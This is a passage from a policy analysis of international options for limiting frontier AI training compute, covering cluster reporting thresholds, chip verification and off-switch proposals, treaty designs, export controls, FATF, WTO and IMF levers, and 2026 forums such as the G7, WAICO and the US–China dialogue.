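Owners would report large clusters, meaning chips linked together so that they can train one model. The 2023 American executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set the reporting level at 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast links between the chips. A cluster of that size needs about 100,000 H100s and, at 40% of top speed, would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, which was the order's threshold for models. The European threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example would pass it in the same 29 days, yet it is ten times too small to report at the American level. Countries that share a threshold for models therefore need a matching one for clusters.

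A developer could also avoid reporting by splitting a training run among several cloud companies. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an older language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and could in theory have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Money launderers similarly divide large deposits into sums too small for banks to report. Governments make banks verify who their customers are, and could require the same of cloud companies. The FATF's mix of common standards and peer review could then help align these checks across countries without a treaty.

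The banking model would miss a company that trains models in its own data centre. Criminals usually need a bank at some point, but such a company has no cloud provider to ask it questions. Cloud companies would also have to share information with one another to recognise a training run split among them.

Developers may not always need a large cluster either. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Mueller, a sceptic whom Ansari cites, argues that governing AI compute would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. His objection would be decisive if frontier developers could train models this way. So far the evidence covers only models up to a twentieth the size of the one in the worked example, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with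 frontier models.

### Which verification tools are ready

Ansari reviewed 20 proposed tools and rated how close each is to practical use. The table shows a selection.

| Readiness | Tools | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, inspections of data centres | Billing records omit privately owned chips, power data cannot identify AI, and inspections need many staff |
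| Needs engineering work | Checks on cloud customers, chip registers, location checks by software | Companies and countries have to share information |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of how a model was trained, off-switches on chips | Nobody has shown that they work against a determined state |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve | No prototype |

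The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature. No expert panel checked them, and classified work may be further ahead. The ratings are still useful because policy proposals often describe billing records and chips that haven't been built as if both were available.

Even the tools in use have weaknesses. Software can recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use with 95% accuracy, but researchers measured that accuracy when nobody was trying to fool the software. Power data alone is less informative because a climate simulation or an ordinary industrial plant could use as much power as ten thousand H100s, which draw about 7 megawatts before cooling. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

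Location checks are more promising. A trusted server sends a chip a coded request and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since the network may be busy, but inspectors can ask the owner to show them a chip that repeatedly fails to reply in time. By one estimate, a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

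To prove how it trained a model, a developer would save copies of the model during training and record the data used between one copy and the next. An inspector could repeat a short stretch of the training and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the method worked reliably, a training history would be hard to fake, but researchers have not yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure at frontier scale.

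The H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed those counters for finding faults, and owners can access them through the chip's control software. Counters that resist tampering would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had started when Ansari published the review in April 2026, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Governments could require such counters because chipmaking is concentrated, and Ansari expects that concentration to last until between 2032 and 2036.

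No chip can resist tampering by a state with a good laboratory and enough time. Ansari argues that chips don't need to, provided the tampering leaves traces. A state can alter individual chips in a laboratory, but altering thousands would be impractical. The greater danger is a hidden weakness that a government inserts during design or manufacture, because it would affect every chip in the series.

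Inspections are the only tool both ready and well suited to a treaty, and the obstacles to them are mostly political. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control for years, and that early agreements relied on satellites and intelligence instead. In the 1990s, American drug companies opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. AI companies would have the same fear, but inspectors could reduce it by checking only a random sample of chips for tampering, without looking at the models.

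### Responses to a breach and the consent they need

Governments could respond to a late report with questions and an inspection, and to a report proven false with a fine or a halt to further chip sales. The fastest response would be a remote switch. Each chip would need a licence that an authority renews at intervals, and would slow down or stop if the licence lapsed. One design that Ansari describes cuts performance to 1%. Unlike an export ban, the switch would work on chips that a company had already installed.

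It would also give whoever holds the licence keys power over other countries' economies. A policy brief from the G20's network of think tanks, written for Brazil's 2024 presidency, recommends that the G20 prohibit remote hardware controls unless there is consensus on their use. The brief argues that no country would let a foreign government have the power to disable its AI systems, and that the threat would push countries to build separate chip industries at great expense. It also warns that states would increase surveillance of what individuals do with computers. It accepts an exception for narrow, dangerous uses, such as autonomous weapons, when the countries concerned agree.

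The objection is convincing against a switch that one government controls, because a hospital in Nairobi or a bank in São Paulo could lose its AI services over a trade dispute with Washington. The objection is weaker against a location check, which shows where a chip is but cannot turn it off, though some governments would resist location checks too.

If decisions require consensus, a country that broke the rule can veto a shutdown, and any member can shut down the others' chips by refusing to approve a licence renewal. A majority vote avoids both problems, as does consensus minus one, the rule the OECD's anti-bribery group uses. Countries would then agree, when they join, to accept decisions they might later dislike. Some chip researchers have proposed licences that need approval from a majority of a group of governments, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

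### Three proposed agreements

Three proposals combine these parts in different ways.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | "Pause button" | US–China-led agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep advanced chips from states without accepted safeguards | Stop training runs above a ceiling anywhere | Prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP for extra scrutiny under national law, rising over time | A ceiling that experts revise | Approval above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ |
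| First members | The United States and allies that make chips | As many countries as possible | The United States and China |
| Main checks | Chip register and audits, later features on chips | Limits built into chips, tracking and audits | Chip tracking, inspectors on site, interviews with researchers |
| After a breach | No further advanced chips | Blocked runs, seized chips and fines | Sanctions, then other means of disruption |

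Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement requires the least at the start. Governments would first set up the register, then audits, then security features on chips. They would not withhold chips from states that lack internationally certified safeguards until the last phase. He models the plan on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states may export nuclear material only to countries with accepted safeguards. He admits that it would encourage smuggling, could antagonise China and might seem to divide the world unfairly into countries that are allowed the technology and countries that are not.

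The agreement is strongest against a small country that hopes to attract developers with lax rules. It is much weaker against a race between the United States and China, because China would probably be outside the agreement and the members that could punish the United States depend on it for chips and security.

The "pause button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues would make a forbidden training run physically difficult as well as illegal. Chips would stop after a fixed number of operations, or work only in approved groups. Al Ramiah and colleagues also distinguish enforcement before a breach, such as a licence check, from enforcement after it, such as a fine. They compare the first to withholding tax from wages, the second to collecting unpaid tax later, and verification, which they treat as a separate step, to a tax audit. They warn that AI could pass critical danger thresholds as early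 as 2027 or 2028. The proposal's weakness is that the tamper-resistant chips would not be widespread until the 2030s, by Ansari's estimate. Until then, a pause would depend on export controls, customer checks and inspections.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, propose by far the strictest limits. Their ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 200-billion-parameter model in the worked example would use 24 times that limit. Because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, they would also restrict research into better algorithms. Otherwise, they argue, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too.

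Their plan is the only one of the three that starts with both leading AI powers, and it fits the prisoner's dilemma best, since each could check the other. But governments would have to halt progress, perhaps for decades, because they judge even a 10% chance of extinction to be unacceptable. A government that thinks the risk is much smaller, or that expects safety research to catch up, would not agree to a halt. They concede that the political will does not yet exist, and they set out a gradual path that begins with transparency.

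The plan also depends on halting larger training runs before developers have trained a model whose use could cause a catastrophe. If such a model already exists, governments would have to control its use as well, because a ban on larger training runs would not affect it. The FSB's warnings about cyberattacks suggest that controls on training alone may already be too late for at least that danger.

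### Export controls and Pax Silica

American export controls are the closest thing to a working rule on compute. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the restrictions a year later. The controls depend on a chip's performance and also cover chipmaking equipment. Japan, the Netherlands and other suppliers have cooperated. In 2024 Belfield judged the controls mostly successful, with relatively little smuggling.

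A seller cannot easily know where a chip goes after the first sale, or whether a restricted customer is renting similar chips through a cloud service. Ansari points out that the controls depend on governments being able to find this out but give them no way to do so. A register and location checks would help. Stricter controls alone might not help because, according to a game-theoretic model that Ansari cites, very strict ones can speed up the development of a rival's chip industry.

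Unlike a common rule, export controls deny chips to selected countries and place no limit on what American developers may train. Washington can also loosen them at will. In December 2025, for example, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. A government that expects the controls to change with the next trade deal has little reason to base its own AI rules on them.

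In December 2025, the United States announced Pax Silica, a wider group meant to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI. By June 2026 it included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean notes that critics call it non-binding and unfocused.

On 15 November 2026, ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They were the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agree to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure together. Sensitive technology here means technology whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage, and critical infrastructure includes ports,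 energy systems and data networks.

The declaration contains no compute threshold, register, reporting duty or inspection. It covers outsiders who might steal or disrupt the members' technology, but not what the members' own companies build. The first ten signatories also did not include two of the most important supplier economies: Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. According to Anews, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

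The signatories did resolve to set up working groups. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists five proposed subjects, including supply-chain cooperation and AI security. A group on either of these two subjects could agree on a common identity number for chips and a format for recording their sale, which would amount to the first phase of Belfield's plan. The members would have a commercial reason to take part, since each wants to know that its partners are not letting chips be diverted. China would not have that reason, and it would be unlikely to report its own chips because it would see a register run by US partners as another export control.

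## Blacklists, market access, chips and loans as reasons to comply

Economic bodies and their members have four ways to give China, or any other reluctant country, a reason to comply. The FATF can list the country publicly, importers can close their markets to it, suppliers can offer or withhold technology, and the IMF can attach conditions to a loan. A joint limit needs a penalty for detected breaches, and any of these could provide it. But they would be hardest to use against the United States and China, which host most frontier developers, because cutting off either country would hurt others the most.

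### How the FATF lists and removes a country

A FATF listing starts with an evaluation. Assessors from other governments check a country's laws against the FATF's 40 recommendations. They then visit the country and rate its effectiveness on each of 11 goals, such as convicting money launderers, as high, substantial, moderate or low. The current round, which began with Belgium and Malaysia, has a tighter timetable and gives more weight to results, according to FATF (2025).

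Poor ratings send the country to a review group. In the previous round, low ratings on six of the 11 goals were enough for this. The country normally has a year to repair the worst gaps. If it does too little, FATF members decide by consensus whether to put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. According to the FATF, a grey-listed country commits to an action plan with deadlines.

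To leave the list, the country has to complete the plan, and assessors visit to confirm the reforms. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco left this way at the October 2026 meeting. Members also warned Vietnam that they would consider "next steps" if it made no tangible progress by the next meeting.

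A separate blacklist names Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to require stricter checks on business with all three, and to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

Grey-listing is not a sanction. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that American banks don't have to apply extra checks to every customer with a link to a grey-listed country. But they must consider the country's controls when they judge the risk of an account for a foreign bank there. Some banks decide the business isn't worth the cost of the checks and drop it, which is known as de-risking.

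### What grey-listing costs a country

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was grey-listed. It covered 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Because capital flows also depend on factors such as American interest rates, global growth and a country's credit rating, Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a statistical method that picks the most useful explanations from a long list, and then estimated what grey-listing added.

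They also checked whether the money had merely moved into informal channels. If it had, the unexplained remainder in a country's balance-of-payments statistics should have risen by a similar amount. It rose only slightly, so most of the fall was probably genuine.

In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing. Banks can see a bad evaluation coming and withdraw before the FATF announces anything. One method predicts both inflows and listings from a large set of economic data, then tests whether the unpredicted parts move together. Another compares flows just before and just after publication. They estimate that listing reduces inflows by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP.

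Earlier results vary even more. The table lists studies by Kudrle (2009), Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016) and Morse (2019), as summarised by Kida and Paetzold, alongside the two newer papers.

| Study | What it measured | Effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | Bank flows in 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect |
| Collin, Cook and Soramaki | Number of payments over the SWIFT bank network, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments into the country |
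| Morse | Bank inflows to 39 countries, 2010–2015 | About 15–16% lower |
| Kida and Paetzold | All capital inflows to 89 economies, 2000–2017 | Lower by 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking and capital inflows | Lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the IMF paper's estimate means a loss of about $1.9 billion in quarterly inflows, compared with $325 million to $650 million under the newer estimate. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the larger one includes more of what banks do in advance.

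A harder problem for all these studies is that the FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, and weak controls may deter investors with or without a list. The comparison around the publication date handles this best, because a country's courts and police change little over such a short period. It found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points, which is good evidence that the listing itself does economic harm.

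After a country leaves the list, only 40–70% of the lost inflows return, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed. Governments therefore have a strong reason to avoid the list, but a weaker one to reform once they are on it.

Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results concern financial flows and do not show that listing reduces money laundering, but Morse found that grey-listing made countries more likely to criminalise terrorist financing. An AI list might likewise persuade a government to pass a safety law without ensuring its officials can test a model. In the least developed countries, the FATF rated 84% of the outcomes it assessed as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Many of those countries would also struggle to meet an AI standard.

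Listing a country puts little burden on the governments that decide to do it, because private banks enforce the listing. The banks lose some business, and much of the remaining burden falls on people with no say in their country's laws, such as families who depend on money from relatives abroad.

### Whether a list can reach a large country

The FATF can list middle-sized powers. South Africa, a G20 member, was on its grey list until October 2025, and Turkey was on it from 2021 to 2024. Both completed their action plans.

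The United States has never been on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) blacklist. In 2016 FATF assessors gave it the lowest rating for preventing criminals from hiding behind companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their real owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. FATF members adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and plan to publish it in December. Its rating on company ownership will show how willing they are to criticize their most powerful member.

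Russia's case shows how consensus protects a large state. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but it has not put Russia on the blacklist, although Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to.

Even if members agreed to list the United States or China, the penalty might not work. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their sample because of its size and other unusual features, and Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing economies. A bank in London can stop dealing with banks in Mozambique at little cost, but it needs banks in New York for dollars.

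An AI grey list would therefore be most useful against a smaller state that offers data centres and lax rules. It would also need private companies to act on it, as banks act on the FATF's list. Lenders, insurers and chip sellers could do so, but they might have no reason to turn down a profitable customer unless their own regulators told them to take the list into account.

### A certificate for each country

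In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a heavier penalty, the loss of export markets. A new international organisation would set minimum standards for AI regulation and certify governments that meet them, leaving national regulators to inspect companies. The proposal excludes military AI.

Certified countries would ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI was part of the supply chain. They could also refuse to sell chips and other inputs to those countries. The organisation could make these restrictions a condition of certification, so a government that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. As more countries joined, those outside would lose access to more markets and suppliers.

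Aviation has a working version of this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The United States makes its own assessments, and if a country fails, its airlines cannot add routes to American airports. The United States downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not open new American routes until September 2023, when Mexico regained its rating. The restriction applied to well-run Mexican airlines too, so they had a reason to press their government for better supervision.

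In shipping, the International Maritime Organization writes the safety rules, and the country where a ship is registered is supposed to enforce them. Ports provide a second check. European ports and their partners publish white, grey and black lists of ship registries, inspect ships from poorly rated registries more often, and can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it.

Inspectors can check planes and ships when they arrive. But customers can reach an AI model over the internet, and a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. If the ban covered every product that AI had helped to design, sell or deliver, it might soon cover most of world trade. Governments could more easily enforce a ban limited to products, such as robots, cars and office software, that contain or connect to a frontier model.

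### What WTO law would allow

Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers rules on goods, members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If a regulation follows such a standard and serves an aim such as safety or national security, WTO judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. An importing country's AI rules would therefore be much easier to defend legally if they followed a standard written by an international body.

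However, the body that sets the standard has to be open. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body ruled that a regional agreement's definition was not an international standard because countries could join the agreement only by invitation. By the same reasoning, a test that the G7 wrote for itself would probably not count as an international standard, but one from a body open to all WTO members could.

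WTO rules against discrimination also require members to treat similar products alike, whether they come from home, a friendly country or a rival. A ban on goods from uncertified countries would be hard to reconcile with these rules, since it could treat two identical robots differently because of where their makers are based. It would also breach the WTO's general prohibition on import bans, unless the importing country could rely on an exception, such as the one for measures that protect human life or health.

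A dispute over shrimp is the closest precedent. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the way Washington applied the ban, for three main reasons:

- Washington had in effect required other countries to copy its own programme, without asking whether a different one worked as well.
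- It had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not with others.
- It had excluded shrimp from boats with turtle-safe nets if the boat's country had no certificate.

The United States then agreed to accept programmes that were comparably effective and allowed safe boats from uncertified countries to export. Malaysia challenged the revised system and lost in 2001.

An AI certificate could pass a similar test if it relied on functional equivalence and if certified countries had first offered everyone serious talks. The third of the 1998 objections is a bigger problem for Trager and colleagues, because they want to certify countries rather than firms. They would probably have to let a safe company in an uncertified country prove separately that it is safe. This would make the system fairer but give the company less reason to press its government for better rules.

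The security exception lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, including trade in arms, supplies for a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019, a WTO panel accepted Russia's use of the exception against Ukraine. In 2022, panels rejected the American claim that it covered tariffs on steel and aluminium, because they found no emergency in international relations. A general fear that AI might become dangerous would probably not qualify as an emergency, though an actual attack with a frontier model might.

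These rules constrain some countries more than others. The United States appealed the steel and aluminium rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members, and kept its tariffs. China and the European Union both belong to a substitute appeal arrangement, so a Chinese complaint against a European AI ban could reach a final ruling. AI sold over the internet usually counts as a service, and the WTO's separate rules on services depend more on what each country has promised for each sector.

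Even a lawful ban might do too much harm at home to be used against the largest economies. A European ban on uncertified American models would take away tools that many European companies rely on, and Washington could respond with tariffs, as it has over digital services taxes. China sells most of its AI at home but exports huge quantities of manufactured goods, so a broad ban on goods made with AI would hurt it badly. It would also hurt the factories and shoppers abroad that depend on those goods. The threat of a ban is much more credible against a small exporter, whose goods buyers can replace.

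### Chips and shared computing as a reward

A reward may be more acceptable than a ban. Belfield suggests an international AI agency that, like the nuclear agency he models it on, would check safeguards as well as promote research and access to AI's benefits. Access to advanced chips would be the main incentive to join. Within each country, he would likewise prevent companies that refused oversight from accumulating enough chips for a frontier training run.

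Shared computing could serve the same purpose without sending any chips abroad. Trager also contributed to *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a 2026 proposal to the G7 by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues. It calls for a multinational partnership to develop frontier models. The partnership would begin with a shared compute cluster for public-interest research, so that governments could gain experience and trust before paying for joint development. It is meant to give mid-sized economies an alternative to depending on a few foreign companies or building everything alone.

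The first stage would be affordable. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100 chips would cost roughly $310 million, excluding the building and electricity, and could pass the European threshold in about a month. But Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of such chips and 5 gigawatts of power. The cluster would attract universities and governments that have little compute, but not a company like OpenAI.

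Bioni and colleagues attach no safety condition to access. The G7 could add one, for example that participating countries require incident reports and let independent experts test models trained on the cluster. Bioni and colleagues also recommend that the G7 guarantee durable access to compute and models, because providers can currently withdraw it. A safety condition would conflict with that guarantee, since a government can't count on access it may lose in a dispute over AI rules. One compromise would be to guarantee computing for hospitals and other public services and make only large training runs conditional.

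The operator of a shared cluster can suspend a user within minutes, but delivered chips are hard to take back. Nuclear suppliers learned this in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Inspections therefore have to continue after delivery.

The United States can use chips as leverage over other countries, but its main suppliers could hardly do the same to it because they depend on it for security. More access to American chips could be a real reward for China, but it would also strengthen a rival of the United States. Export controls already deny China many of these chips, so Washington could relax them in return for verified limits. That offer may be losing value, though. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one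 of Nvidia's chips, as Beijing promoted domestic alternatives. Countries with little money and no chip industry of their own have the most to gain from such an offer.

### What the IMF may ask of its members

The IMF reviews each member's economy, usually once a year. All members, including the United States and China, must take part. Since 2012 these reviews have covered any domestic policy that significantly affects a country's own stability or the world's. IMF staff could therefore ask what would happen to American banks if investors lost faith in AI companies, or if a cyberattack disabled a supplier that many banks share. They would have much less basis for asking how OpenAI tests whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Countries can also ignore the IMF's advice.

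Loans come with stronger obligations, but the IMF's guidelines limit conditions to measures that are critical to the programme's success or to monitoring it. Some programmes include reforms against money laundering, because weak controls can cut a country off from foreign banks. Conditions on AI would need a similar economic link. For example, the IMF could object if a borrower with a large deficit planned to subsidise electricity for data centres, but it could hardly make the loan depend on a test for dangerous model abilities.

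Members can widen the IMF's work. In 2022 they created a fund for long-term loans that help countries cope with climate change and prepare for pandemics. But in April 2025 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, accused the IMF of "mission creep" and criticised its work on climate. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, enough to block major decisions that need 85%.

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, asked for safeguards rather than new powers at the annual meetings in Bangkok on 16 October 2026. She said that without safeguards "the risks may exceed the opportunities" (Business Standard, *AI risks may outweigh benefits without safeguards, warns IMF chief*), and compared AI to a Formula One race without barriers to protect the spectators. She also supported industry self-regulation, because she thought governments were badly placed to oversee such a fast-changing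 field. She said the countries with the largest AI sectors, including the United States, China and India, should be involved, along with those in the supply chain. She limited the IMF's role to subjects such as productivity, jobs and financial stability.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark went further than Georgieva on the same panel. He said that testing and disclosure should not be completely voluntary and that "it cannot only be companies making these decisions", as Broadband Breakfast's *IMF-World Bank Meetings Focus on Global Risks and Potential Benefits of AI* (2026) reports.

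The IMF can apply mild pressure without a new mandate through its published index of how well prepared countries are for AI, which covers infrastructure, skills, innovation, and regulation and ethics. In October 2025 Georgieva said the world was "falling shortest" on regulation and ethics, according to CNA's *IMF chief says world lacks ethical, regulatory base*. A poor score can embarrass a government, but the index measures general readiness for AI, so a country can score well without testing any frontier models.

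### The argument over "super intelligence"

The International Monetary and Financial Committee, the ministers and central bankers who guide the IMF's work, had trouble agreeing on what to call AI. The Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the committee failed for the eighth time to agree on any joint statement. Before the October meeting, the United States pressed other members to replace "artificial intelligence" with President Trump's term, "super intelligence". Lars Klingbeil, the German finance minister, refused to use it. Negotiators also considered "new technology", Financial Express reports.

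The committee settled on the term "advanced intelligence technologies". The chair issued the statement under his own name on 17 October but told Reuters that all members had agreed to the language, according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks*. Members acknowledged that these technologies had raised investment and trade, but warned that their uncertain impact could make the financial system more vulnerable.

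The committee's members did not ask for loan conditions or a safety standard in their statement. One of the statement's five mentions of the new term concerns analysis and advice within the IMF's existing mandate, and the committee says it looks forward to further analysis and recommendations, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ending wars, establishing lasting peace remain essential conditions for sustainable global growth*. A commentary in Arab News, *The battle to define AI is really a battle for power* (2026), counts the five mentions and overstates their effect when it argues that the term opens the door wide to regulation. The commentary also points out that the term is so broad that it could include quantum computing, so any later rule would need its own definition.

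Erin Browne, a senior US Treasury official, said in Bangkok that the IMF was too focused on the risks of AI and should pay more attention to its economic benefits. Because the United States is the IMF's largest shareholder, staff recommendations on AI are likely to stay focused on jobs, investment and bank stability.

Loan conditions would reach the wrong countries. Neither the United States nor China has borrowed from the IMF for decades, and the countries that do borrow rarely have frontier developers. Conditions would also be hard for the IMF to enforce, because withholding money from a country in a financial crisis over a missing AI law could deepen the crisis and spread it to the country's neighbours and creditors.

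## Which countries take part and how they decide

Economic pressure can influence a small country, but no economic body can force the United States or China to accept a rule on frontier AI, so a joint limit would need the consent of both. Governments disagree about whether to seek agreement within a club of allies, between the two powers alone, or among all countries. By late 2026 each approach had its own forum.

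### Where the compute is and where the harm falls

The United States and China host most of the world's AI computing power. Researchers working with Epoch AI, an American research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. These shares are approximate because the data covered only 10–20% of the global total. According to Quartz, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the two countries' combined share of the world's computing capacity at nine-tenths.

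The shares also depend on the counting method. The Epoch estimate counts a data centre towards the country where it is located. If an American company builds one in the United Arab Emirates, the Emirati share rises, even though the company decides what to train there and the US government controls the export of the chips.

A criminal who uses a frontier model to break into a shared software supplier could cause harm almost anywhere, such as by disrupting a hospital in Peru or a bank in Kenya. The United Nations has 193 members, so about 190 governments have an interest in rules that could succeed or fail depending on what two others do.

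A limit on large training runs could start as an agreement between the two countries with the most compute, since all the others together would add only about a tenth of the total. But such a deal would serve those two countries first. They might, for example, cap training runs but still refuse to let other countries test the finished models. They would also need help from the few other countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment.

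### The G7 and the companies' offer at Évian

On 17 June 2026 the G7 leaders held a working lunch in Évian, France, with the heads of several AI companies. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with "the international democratic community", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the nations to "resist the temptation to splinter". OpenAI's Sam Altman told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to companies like his.

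Rules agreed through the G7 would give the companies a single standard for their richest markets. For governments, the G7 has the advantage of including the United States, which has the most compute, and its seven members can agree on a text faster than the G20 can.

The Brookings commentary recommends that the G7 accept the offer with two changes. Governments and civil society should help write the standards, and the standards should be enforceable, because otherwise they are only suggestions. It also recommends that the standards cover how companies behave in the market, including whether they give outside developers access to computing power and submit to audits of their conduct. It discusses dangerous model abilities much less, and it leaves open who would act against an American company if the American government declined to.

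Its two precedents are the FATF and the Basel Committee. It wrongly describes the Basel Committee as a G7 creation after the 2008 crisis, but central bank governors founded the committee in 1974. The FATF is a better example because the G7 did start it, in 1989, and its standards now reach far beyond its members. But most of the countries that apply those standards had no part in writing the original rules, and none of the 15 countries and territories on the FATF's first list of uncooperative jurisdictions, published in 2000, was a member. A G7 standard for AI could spread in the same way and cause the same resentment.

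The G7 summit also showed its smaller members how much they depend on the US. Quartz reports that leaders debated a plan to give only trusted allies access to American AI systems, and that the export controls the Trump administration had placed on Anthropic's frontier models featured prominently. Joining a US-led group might secure that access, but the US could still withdraw it.

### China's new organisation in Shanghai

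China was not invited to Évian. On the day of the lunch its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global AI cooperation organisation open to every country. Another official criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches to tech development".

A month later, on 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Arab48, an Arabic news site, adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. At least four founders (China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia) also belong to the G20, where any of them can block a text.

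According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. China can offer these countries immediate help because many Chinese models are free to download, while American ones are usually behind paywalls. A government with little compute may value a usable model and some training for its engineers more than a seat at a safety negotiation.

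The WAICO agreement's stated aim is to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". In its two accounts, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, mentions no compute threshold, test or inspection, and does not explain how members will vote. Because China founded WAICO, the US is unlikely to accept its rules, just as China is unlikely to accept those of a US-led standards body.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023. He also warned that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His warning applies to Évian and would apply equally to a body in which one founder holds nearly all the compute.

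### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also begun to deal directly with each other. On 25 September 2026, during Xi's state visit, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology and a channel for reporting incidents. Beijing confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

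The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's (2026) *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before Trump's trip to Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. He said it was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and ensure that each side warned the other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

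After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this, so neither side has a text to hold the other to. The agreement also concerns how armies use AI, whereas most proposals for frontier AI concern how companies build it.

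No third country can veto a channel with two members, and each side can stop cooperating if the other cheats, which is the simplest penalty for breaking a limit. So far, however, the two governments have agreed only to share information, and a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan could damage the relationship the channel depends on at any time.

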